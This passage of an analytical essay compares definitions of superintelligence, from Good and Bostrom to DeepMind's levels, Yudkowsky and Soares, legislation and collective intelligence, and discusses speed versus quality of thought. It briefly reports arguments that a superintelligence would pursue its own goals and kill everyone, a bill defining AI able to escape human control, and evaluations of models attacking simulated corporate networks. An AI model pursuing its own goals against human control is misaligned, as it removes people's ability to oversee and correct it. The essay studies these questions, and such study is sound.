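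Bostrom probably did not intend this weaker reading. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–13 survey that asked AI researchers and philosophers to assume machines could already do most professions as well as a typical human, then estimate the chance of machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median estimate was 10% within two years of that point and 75% within 30 years. The 30-year median was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI, but 50% among the most cited AI researchers.

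That question is stricter than Bostrom's definition about whom a machine must surpass but looser about the range of abilities, so the answers are not forecasts of superintelligence as he defined it. Even its simple terms were unclear. One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained whether "most professions" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have.

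### Any person, the best experts, or everybody together

Good required his machine to surpass "any man however clever", which can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, the machine must beat every person at every intellectual activity, including the best expert in each field. On the other reading, it must beat each person's abilities taken together. Suppose a system scores 90 in mathematics, law and medicine, and the leading specialist in each subject scores 95 in that subject and 40 in the other two. The system meets the second standard because its average is 90 and each specialist's is about 58, but it fails the stricter one because each specialist beats it in their own field. Good wrote "all the intellectual activities", which favours the stricter reading.

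Surpassing the best expert in each field is far from surpassing humanity as a whole, the standard that Muehlhauser and Salamon used. Imagine a system that is better than any living engineer at every part of designing a computer chip, and as productive as 100 of the best. If a new chip takes 10,000 engineer-years, the system will need 100 years. A company with 5,000 engineers will need two years, provided that they share the work without waste. The system therefore meets Good's standard but not Muehlhauser and Salamon's. Fifty copies would match the company. Whether being fast or numerous makes an intellect superintelligent is a separate question, and Bostrom addresses it by distinguishing speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

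Two more recent texts also use a collective standard. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, describes it as outperforming "collective human expertise". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, to mean a system that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually all domains. At a minimum, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 years of expert work in at most one year.

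The definition has an odd proviso that the experts have only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues added it because people become more capable as their tools improve. If people could use any tool, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so nothing could ever surpass humanity. Fixing a date prevents this, but it also means that a system could qualify as a superintelligence by beating the experts of 2010 while losing to today's experts, who have AI to help them.

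They considered another definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to what it can do. They rejected it partly because it might set the bar much higher, and partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, even though people would still have to get the system to produce things they found worthwhile.

### The top of DeepMind's scale, and Yudkowsky and Soares

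An older and better-known scale from Google DeepMind compares systems with individuals. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the performance levels, which start at "No AI". An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. At Level 5, "Superhuman", a system outperforms 100% of humans. A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence.

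Percentiles stop at 100, so the scale cannot show whether a system "greatly" exceeds human performance, as Bostrom's definition requires. A system slightly better than the best person in every field and one a thousand times better would both be at Level 5.

This scale treats generality even more crudely, classing every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this two-way division. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality. The criticism matters most at the top of the scale. If a system were superhuman at everything it could do and slowly learned to do more, it would change from a narrow AI into a superintelligence at some unspecified point. The skill that moved it from one category to the other might be trivial.

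*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their definition, as quoted in *if anyone builds it everyone dies another semi outsider*, a review on the forum LessWrong, requires a mind to be far better than any person at "almost every" kind of problem in prediction and steering. Prediction means working out what the world is like and what will happen next, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen result.

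*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a higher standard than the book does. It distinguishes superhuman AI from superintelligent AI. Superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, though perhaps only mildly, and top humans may still win at a few tasks. Neither individuals nor "real-world groups" can compete with superintelligent AI in any practically important domain. The book's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, whereas the website's also compares it with organisations. Real organisations are easier to beat than the perfectly coordinated experts that Genewein and colleagues imagine.

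*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the magazine Reason, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares merge understanding with acting. It argues that if intelligence includes steering the world, any sufficiently intelligent system is bound to reshape it, so their definition already contains their conclusion. This would be a good objection if they had defined intelligence as a tendency to steer, but they define it as being good at solving steering problems. That is an ability, and a brilliant strategist can have it without using it. The claim that powerful AIs will have goals of their own and pursue them stubbornly is separate, so critics can reject it and keep the definition. The website supports that claim on the grounds that pursuing goals stubbornly is useful for many tasks.

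El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that writers use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. They reserve "ultraintelligence", Good's word, for an AI that surpasses all human intelligence and can also improve its own architecture. Good had inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Their definition assumes this ability instead, which leaves open whether a machine that surpasses people in everything else would have it.

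### Narrow superintelligence

A narrow superintelligence greatly exceeds every human in one domain and is of little or no use outside it. Bostrom called such systems "domain-specific" superintelligences, and Erler and Müller give Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples. AlphaZero is a little less narrow than Deep Blue because it plays Go and the Japanese game shogi as well as chess. The DeepMind scale's top category for narrow systems is "Superhuman Narrow AI". The version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts AlphaZero in that category, together with AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish.

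Such systems meet every part of Bostrom's definition except the range, so a narrow superintelligence is not a superintelligence in his main sense. Genewein and colleagues explicitly rule out AlphaFold and AlphaGo, an earlier Go program. They call AlphaGo superhuman in its domain, but on the DeepMind scale it is a "Virtuoso", one level below superhuman. For a program that can beat almost any player, the choice between the two levels depends on whether an occasional loss to a champion counts.

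Whether an AI is narrow is harder to judge when its domain is not a game. Erler and Müller discuss a proposal for an AI adviser on moral questions that would be better informed than any human expert, and they hold that it need not be an AGI. But good moral advice about a medical treatment or a business deal requires a lot of knowledge about medicine or business, and about people, so an adviser that was superhuman on all moral questions might have to be nearly general.

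A narrow superintelligence could matter as much as a general one. A system that was superintelligent only at designing machines would be enough for Good's loop. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about conflict in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, writing that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage. If they are right, the events that people associate with superintelligence could happen before any system meets Bostrom's definition.

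### The strongest systems of late 2026

Current AI comes closest to superintelligence in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When the set launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch corrected the set in June 2026, leaving 43 problems, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems.

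The FrontierMath problems come from different specialities, and probably no single mathematician could solve them all. Astra's results are therefore good evidence that it surpasses any one person at solving hard problems with definite answers. They are weaker evidence that it "greatly exceeds" people, because people wrote the problems and know the answers, and the test can't measure how much further a system could go once it has no problems left to solve. FrontierMath also doesn't test the ability to decide which questions are worth asking, which is part of a mathematician's work.

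OSWorld 2.0 tests AI agents on more ordinary computer tasks, and agents have not saturated the benchmark. It has two kinds of score, and confusing them can make an agent look much better or worse than it is. A partial score gives credit for the parts of a task that the agent gets right, while a full-completion score counts only the tasks it finishes entirely. An agent that got 90% of every task right would have a partial score of 90% and a full-completion score of zero. Partial scores are useful for tracking progress, but full completion is the fairer comparison with a competent employee, who is expected to finish the whole task.

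People make mistakes too, so an imperfect score on OSWorld 2.0 does not prove that they do better. Burnell and colleagues insist that a proper comparison needs people to do the same tasks under the same conditions. But an intellect that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains should have little trouble with office software. Genewein and colleagues similarly consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be even an AGI.

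The verdicts on the strongest systems are therefore as follows:

- Good's definition excludes them because of the word "all". A single intellectual activity at which some person is as good would be enough.
- Both of Bostrom's definitions exclude them on range, by "practically every field" in 1998 and "virtually all domains" in 2014.
- The wording in Müller and Bostrom's survey is more lenient, but "most professions" still excludes them. So many professions consist largely of work on a computer that a system has to be able to finish such work reliably.
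- Level 5 of the DeepMind scale excludes them as general systems. Stockfish qualifies as a narrow one, and Astra has a fair claim in mathematical problem solving, because Level 5 requires no particular margin.
- Yudkowsky and Soares's book excludes them by "almost every", and their website also by the requirement that groups of people be unable to compete.
- Genewein and colleagues exclude them both on range and because they would have to outperform whole research fields.

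In nearly every case, whether a system counts as a superintelligence depends on the range of tasks it can do. If agents became reliable at ordinary work, the definitions would start to give different results, and the choice of comparison class would matter much more.

### How firms, campaigners and governments use the word

Companies tend to put an adjective before "superintelligence" describing whom it is for. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal one to help them reach their goals. He gave no test for when Meta had built it, and an assistant well short of Bostrom's standard could do most of what he described.

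Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, used "humanist superintelligence" in a November 2025 essay to mean very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits. He expected it to tend towards particular domains, and gave "medical superintelligence" as an example. A system confined to medicine would be a narrow superintelligence in Bostrom's terms. Suleyman was more specific than Zuckerberg, but mostly about purpose and control, and he set no level of ability that a system must reach.

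Campaigners against superintelligence need a definition more, because they have to say what they want to stop. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's 2014 definition but replaces "humans" with "all humans", which could still mean either each person or everybody together. The ban would not cover Suleyman's medical system, because it applies only to AI that outperforms humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks.

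A law needs a definition that a regulator can apply to a particular system. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and could modify itself in ways that let it escape human control. The definition also covers AI that could easily be modified to have these features.

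This is by far the lowest bar of any definition here. Under the bill, a superintelligence only has to "match" people, not surpass them, and "most" is a weaker requirement than "virtually all". An ordinary AGI that worked autonomously and could alter its own code might well qualify. A lawmaker who wants to act before a system is out of control has a reason to set the bar low. But readers who took "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense would misjudge which systems Congress was regulating. The strongest systems of late 2026 are also much closer to this definition than to his, and a dispute about whether they meet it would probably be about what counts as "most".

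In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and other outlets reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can adopt these measures without deciding whether any of its systems is a superintelligence, so the accord, unlike the Statement's ban, can work without a definition of the term.

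A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and presented the term as one both sides had accepted, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese name plainly covers the models that companies already sell, but whether the American name does depends on what "super intelligence" means. No existing model is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

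## Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

An intellect could greatly exceed human performance, as Bostrom's definition requires, simply by thinking faster. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, a speed superintelligence. *Quality superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". That wording is circular, so the term has to be explained mostly through comparisons. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom pointed to the gaps between people and other animals, and between people with and without particular mental abilities.

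Vinge (1993) had already made a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and thought that "strong superhumanity" would take more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

If speed can stand in for quality, faster computers might be enough to keep Good's loop going. Otherwise, somebody or something has to keep finding better ways to think.

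### A working day at 10,000 times human speed

Suppose a mind runs 10,000 times faster than ours. The table shows how long it has to think while various periods pass outside.

| Time outside | Time for the fast mind |
|---|---|
| One second | 2.8 hours |
| One minute | 6.9 days |
| An eight-hour working day | 9.1 years |
| One week | 192 years |

Since the mind needs no sleep or weekends, it can work 80,000 hours in its nine years, about as many as in a 40-year career. Bostrom's examples, which Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, mostly fit these figures. He imagined such a mind reading a book in a few seconds and writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He also imagined it watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, but a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which would be about 75 minutes for the mind.

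The outside world does not speed up with the mind. If a colleague takes a minute to answer a question, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's experiences a wait of about a week, and a week-long experiment seems to last almost two centuries. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, of which they spend 90 thinking and ten waiting for experiments. The fast mind does the thinking in 13 minutes but still waits ten days, so it finishes only about ten times sooner. A further increase in speed could save only those 13 minutes. To do much better, the mind would have to use its spare time to find a way to manage with fewer experiments.

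### Speeding up the agent, the environment or both

Marcus Hutter, co-author of the universal intelligence measure, also considered what happens when a mind's surroundings speed up. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he again pictured an agent and an environment that respond to each other.

- If both speed up by the same factor, nothing changes between them. The agent makes the same decisions on the same information, and without an outside clock it cannot tell that anything has happened.
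- If only the agent speeds up, it can reason more about each observation. From its point of view the environment has slowed down, so it gets less new information per hour of its own time.
- If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision, as a worker would whose slow colleagues began to answer at once. It also has less time to reason about what it learns.

Hutter expected both kinds of gain to run out. A mind with limited computing power can use only so much information, and there may also be a limit to what any mind can get from thinking longer about the same facts. In noughts and crosses, for example, extra speed cannot improve the play of someone who already has a perfect strategy.

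Whether the faster agent counts as more intelligent therefore depends partly on whose time is measured. It makes better decisions per hour of outside time, but not necessarily per hour of its own. Universal intelligence doesn't take response time into account, so two agents with identical responses get the same score even if one takes a second and the other a year. Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested adding a penalty for using resources. That would favour an agent whose program needed fewer steps, but not one that ran the same program on more hardware.

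Hutter called a rapid increase in computing power a speed explosion and argued that it need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds in a simulated world that runs on faster and faster computers. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, the pace of life feels the same to them. An inhabitant with a view of the real world would see it slow down, and the people in it would look slower but no less intelligent.

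People outside could record the simulation and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their equipment could not keep up. Hutter adds that an advanced society would have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. The inhabitants would experience ordinary life while outsiders saw noise, so both might fail to recognise an intelligence explosion.

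His argument about the inhabitants works for a sealed simulation. But an AI system that designs chips or drugs has to deal with the ordinary world, so it is closer to the case in which only the agent speeds up. His argument about outsiders is weaker, because they could do more than watch. They could ask the inhabitants to prove a theorem that had defeated mathematicians for a century, then check the proof. A correct proof would show that somebody had done a great deal of good mathematics, but not whether it took a better mathematician a day or an ordinary one a simulated millennium.

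### The argument that only speed and memory differ

The difference between those two mathematicians may not be fundamental. Any universal computer can carry out any procedure that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with unlimited paper and patience can do the same by following the instructions one step at a time. If minds work by computation, a person could in principle simulate a quality superintelligence by hand. The apparent difference in quality would then come down to speed and memory.

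Simulating a human brain by hand is possible only in principle. Hutter cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Even at ten seconds per operation, a person would need more than 300 million years to simulate one second of its activity.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected the idea that future AIs will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He argued that very simple machines cannot compute everything that others can, but above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and some are just slower. He agreed that a person who thought 10,000 times faster would be impressive, but held that the rest of us could still understand events by replaying them in extreme slow motion.

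The physicist David Deutsch goes further, arguing that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. To claim that we lack something no machine could supply is to claim that part of the world cannot be explained, which he considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural. In an interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*, he applied the same reasoning to AGI, arguing that whatever technology made an AI think faster than a brain could also speed up our own thinking, so people and AGIs would have the same range.

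But something can have an explanation that we are unable to grasp. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, yet it is true of their world and is not supernatural. Deutsch's argument works only if there is a single threshold for understanding and people are already above it. The theory of computation establishes such a threshold for running programs, but Deutsch himself treats explaining as a further ability. One participant in the online discussion also objected that a human mind is finite, and that a limit on how much it can hold in effect limits which theories it can entertain. Deutsch would add memory, but that helps only if the person can still understand how the parts of a theory fit together.

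### Dogs, apes and the right program

Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Aaronson can accept this, because a dog cannot follow written instructions and so falls below his threshold. But this means that the dog lacks something other than speed. Deutsch makes a similar concession about apes. He told Patel that an ape could probably be given a fully human intellect, but only by making intricate changes to its neurons to transfer a human mind's program. Running the ape's existing program faster would not be enough.

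The program matters above the threshold too. The same laptop can run a strong chess program or one that picks its moves at random, and a faster laptop would not improve the random one. Universality guarantees that the laptop can run the strong program, but somebody has to write it. Someone who followed the strong program's instructions by hand would play excellent chess, very slowly, and might have no idea how to write such a program.

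Finding a procedure is itself a computation, so quality does reduce to speed and memory if both are unlimited, but no realistic speed-up could replace it. With unlimited time, a person could write out every possible proof in order of length, check each one, and eventually reach a proof of any provable theorem. But if proofs are written in an alphabet of ten symbols, each extra symbol of length multiplies the number of strings to check by ten. A mind that is 10,000 times faster could therefore search only four symbols further in the same time, reaching proofs of 24 symbols instead of 20. A mathematician who can tell which lines are worth trying may find a proof thousands of symbols long.

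The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in a debate that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Aaronson had argued that almost anyone would call a simulated Einstein running 1,000 times faster superintelligent. Given the physics of 1904, he said, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker replied that a thousandfold speed-up hardly matters when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that scientists also have to wait for data. Aaronson answered that his simulation already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through those theories before he sped it up.

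Aaronson is right about his example, which combines quality with speed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis considered speed alone. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910, who rejected relativity and atomic theory, running 1,000 times faster, and expected thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthrough. He also doubted that anyone could say how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered after general relativity. A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson used a standard based on quality, in which a superintelligence would be as far beyond John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. He said he did not mean "mere memory or calculation speed".

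### What extra computation does for AI systems

Researchers can test part of this with AI models by giving the same model more computation for each question. They usually measure the amount in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that can use ten times as many tokens is much like one that thinks ten times faster before a deadline. Its training has not changed, so any improvement comes from the extra computation.

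A larger token budget often improves a model's performance substantially. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least ten million tokens. AISI also tested seven models on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain, and the researchers saw no plateau. Going from ten million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

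The same experiment shows that performance depends heavily on the model. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the corporate attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Even if GPT-4o had improved by 59% with every tenfold increase in tokens, it would have needed about 6,000 times as many to catch up. Tokens are an imperfect measure, since one model may use more computation per token than another, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to thinking time.

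On other tests, extra computation soon stops helping. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. More computation helped most where agents could check their own work, for instance by running code. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on search tasks and found no statistically reliable gain from budgets above 112,000 tokens.

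A simple calculation shows why checking matters and why the gains vary so much. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a model can make 10,000 attempts at a problem and recognise a correct answer when it produces one. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, success is almost certain. If the chance is one in a billion, the overall chance of success is only about one in 100,000. If the model cannot recognise correct answers, more attempts mainly give it more wrong ones to choose from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes the same pattern, in which extra computation helps most for models of intermediate ability, because a weak model mostly repeats its failures and a strong one has little left to gain.

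Better models can also use more computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the two oldest models tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier on FrontierMath problems, while newer ones generally kept improving with larger compute budgets. If this holds more widely, an increase in quality makes later increases in speed more valuable, and a plateau in one generation of models is little evidence of a plateau in the next.

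It is harder to show that a problem is permanently beyond a model. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and concluded that extra computation cannot help once a problem lies beyond a model's "fundamental deductive horizon". Its evidence is that scores stopped rising at the budgets tested, but the scores would look the same if a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of solving the remaining problems.

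*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) examined persistent errors in models that answer questions about images. It tracked accuracy on each question as computation increased, counting both longer reasoning and larger models. Among the cases it classed as "ceiling bound", 85.3% still had accuracy below 20% in the highest quarter of computation, and only 6.6% reached 50%. Some of these failures may come from details the models missed in the image. More reasoning would not fix those, just as faster thinking cannot give Hutter's agent information it has not received.

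## Whether groups, firms and societies of agents count

Besides speed and quality superintelligence, Bostrom describes collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Its members could be people, AI agents or a mixture. If groups can qualify, Good's loop might not need a machine cleverer than every person, because enough well-organised ordinary minds might design better AI systems than any existing laboratory can.

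### More members or better organisation

According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 5*, a collective can grow stronger by adding members or organising them better, and it is best at tasks its members can divide up and do in parallel. Searching a million pages for one name is an ideal case, since a thousand readers can finish almost a thousand times sooner than one.

Speed helps with a wider range of tasks than adding people does. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would finish only when the luckiest of them found it. The reading-group guide suggests that a comparably fast single mind could do anything a collective can, because it could work through the parts in turn without explaining them to colleagues. A group may benefit from its members knowing different things,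 but a fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

Explaining things to colleagues takes more time and effort as a group grows. If everyone talks to everyone else, n members form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950, which is 110 times as many. Managers, written records and fixed procedures reduce the communication needed, which is one reason better organisation can matter as much as more members.

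In the discussion below the guide, one participant claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so the total stayed flat. This participant blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot even be aware of most of what others publish. A graphene researcher replied that the easy discoveries are made first. The first graphene experiment was fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but each later one was much harder. The researcher also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

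The figures come from counts of advances on a few lists, which may favour a similar number of famous names from every period, so the figures are weak evidence that extra scientists contribute nothing. But on either explanation, a thousand times as many scientists would produce much less than a thousand times as many major discoveries.

### Whether humanity or a large firm already qualifies

No existing group can be a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because it would have to vastly outperform every current system, including itself. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* therefore says that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, and that they come closest to the collective kind. Bostrom's general definition compares a system with "humans", whereas the collective one compares a group with today's best groups, so modern science as a whole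 might well qualify by the standards of 1500.

Bostrom denied in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are intellects at all. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (Bingley, Haslam and Wiles, 2024) extends Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence to groups, to the extent that their members share higher-level goals and act as a collective. A firm meets these conditions fairly well. Humanity knows far more than any firm but hardly meets them, because its members spend much of their effort working against one another.

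A forum post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, argues for calling organisations intelligent because economists routinely treat them as having preferences and they have a great deal of power to satisfy those preferences. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. The post reports that Muehlhauser disagreed in conversation because he thought organisations were less versatile than people. That objection seems weak, since a firm can assign any employee to any task and so can do whatever any one of them can do.

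In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky argues against treating corporations as superintelligences. He grants that they have general intelligence, because they consist of people, but argues that their advantage over individuals depends on the task. Boeing's best airliner is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone, because thousands of people can work on separate parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have played as well as its strongest player, or perhaps slightly better, and would not have beaten the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that firms often seem to plan less shrewdly than their own chief executives.

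Two of Yudkowsky's other points bear on an intelligence explosion. A corporation thinks no faster than its employees, and it cannot improve the basic thought processes it relies on, because these happen in its employees' heads. Both points assume that people do the thinking. Once AI systems carry out a substantial part of a firm's research, as Anthropic says they do, the firm can speed up and redesign some of its workers. Such a firm might start an intelligence explosion, but mainly because of its AI, so it would hardly count against his argument.

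### Kasparov against the World

Arbital also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played White over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They chose Black's moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. The game is a useful test because the group had one goal and had to agree on every move.

The World Team did much more than vote. The organisers recruited four strong teenage players to recommend moves, and anyone could discuss the game on a public forum. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of the continuations that forum members had examined, so they could build on one another's analysis without repeating it. She found a new tenth move that made the game much more complicated, and voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Anatoly Karpov had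 easily beaten an online crowd in 1996, so this way of organising the players probably helped a great deal.

Later computer analysis showed that the position after Black's 50th move was a draw with best play. Black lost the draw on move 54, when the voters followed Krush's advice to push a pawn. The other three analysts had recommended queen moves that would have kept the draw, so the group had found good enough moves but failed to choose one.

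Even 50,000 players working as a team could not beat one exceptional person, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. Thousands of people can explore different continuations in parallel, but somebody still has to weigh them and choose one move, and adding people does little to improve that judgement.

But the game is also good evidence that organising people improves their performance. The team came close to drawing with the best player in the world, which few if any of its members could have expected to do alone. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into another game. He also admitted afterwards that he had been reading the team's forum, so he could follow its plans while it had to guess his. A fairer match might have ended in a draw, but even that would have been far from greatly exceeding human performance.

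### A general factor for groups

One chess game cannot show whether a group would also be good at other tasks. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have a general ability that carries across tasks. They studied 699 people, first in 40 groups of three and then in 152 groups of two to five. The groups worked together on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources.

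Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, just as individuals do on the parts of an intelligence test. Woolley and colleagues used factor analysis to extract a general factor, which they called *c* by analogy with *g*. Bingley and colleagues report that it accounted for 43% of the variation in performance. A group's *c* correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of its cleverest member (0.19), each of which accounted for less than 4% of the variation in *c*. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if they shared the talking more evenly.

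Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and argued that a general factor explained little of groups' performance on many of the individual tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups that made little effort on any task could produce positive correlations between tasks, even if groups had no general ability.

In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how well a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. The larger sample makes it harder to dismiss *c* as an accident of the original data. But this was not an independent check, because Woolley and Thomas Malone, who both worked on the 2010 paper, were among Riedl's co-authors.

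Even if *c* is real, it only measures how groups differ from one another. If every committee in a study did worse than its best member would have done alone, some committees could still be consistently better than others, and the analysis would then find a strong general factor. So *c* cannot show that groups are more intelligent than individuals, let alone that a group of thousands could be a superintelligence.

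### The claim that intelligence explosions have always been social

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which one mind makes itself more and more intelligent, is almost certainly wrong. It holds that human intelligence is already a property of groups, so even "human level" is an unclear standard. *machine learning futures 6* made a similar complaint about Bostrom's book in 2016. It argues that individual intelligence evolved through people's need to model one another and plan together, and is therefore hard to separate from collective intelligence.

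Evans and his co-authors apply "intelligence explosion" to several past episodes. They say each one created a new social unit of thought without upgrading individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let people build on knowledge that none of them could have worked out alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. They see language models, which are trained on what people have written, as continuing the series. The next explosion would come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and the copies could do the same.

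As an example of an institution surpassing its members, they describe a Sumerian scribe who kept the accounts for a grain store without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy. They conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

The accounts let the scribe do something he could not have done alone. But his ignorance of their function does not make them intelligent, just as a bee's ignorance of what pollination does for an orchard does not make the orchard more intelligent than the bee. The accounts also fail the breadth requirement in Legg and Hutter's definition, because they dealt only with grain, while the scribe could learn a language, settle a quarrel or build a boat. The example works better if "the system" means the whole administration, including its scribes. Like a modern firm, it could then do anything its members could and some things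 that no member could do alone.

The history also only partly supports the argument. According to the social brain hypothesis, primate intelligence grew with group size because larger groups favoured larger brains. That would mean individual brains changed as well as social life. Language and writing fit the argument better, because people kept gaining knowledge and power long after their brains had stopped changing much.

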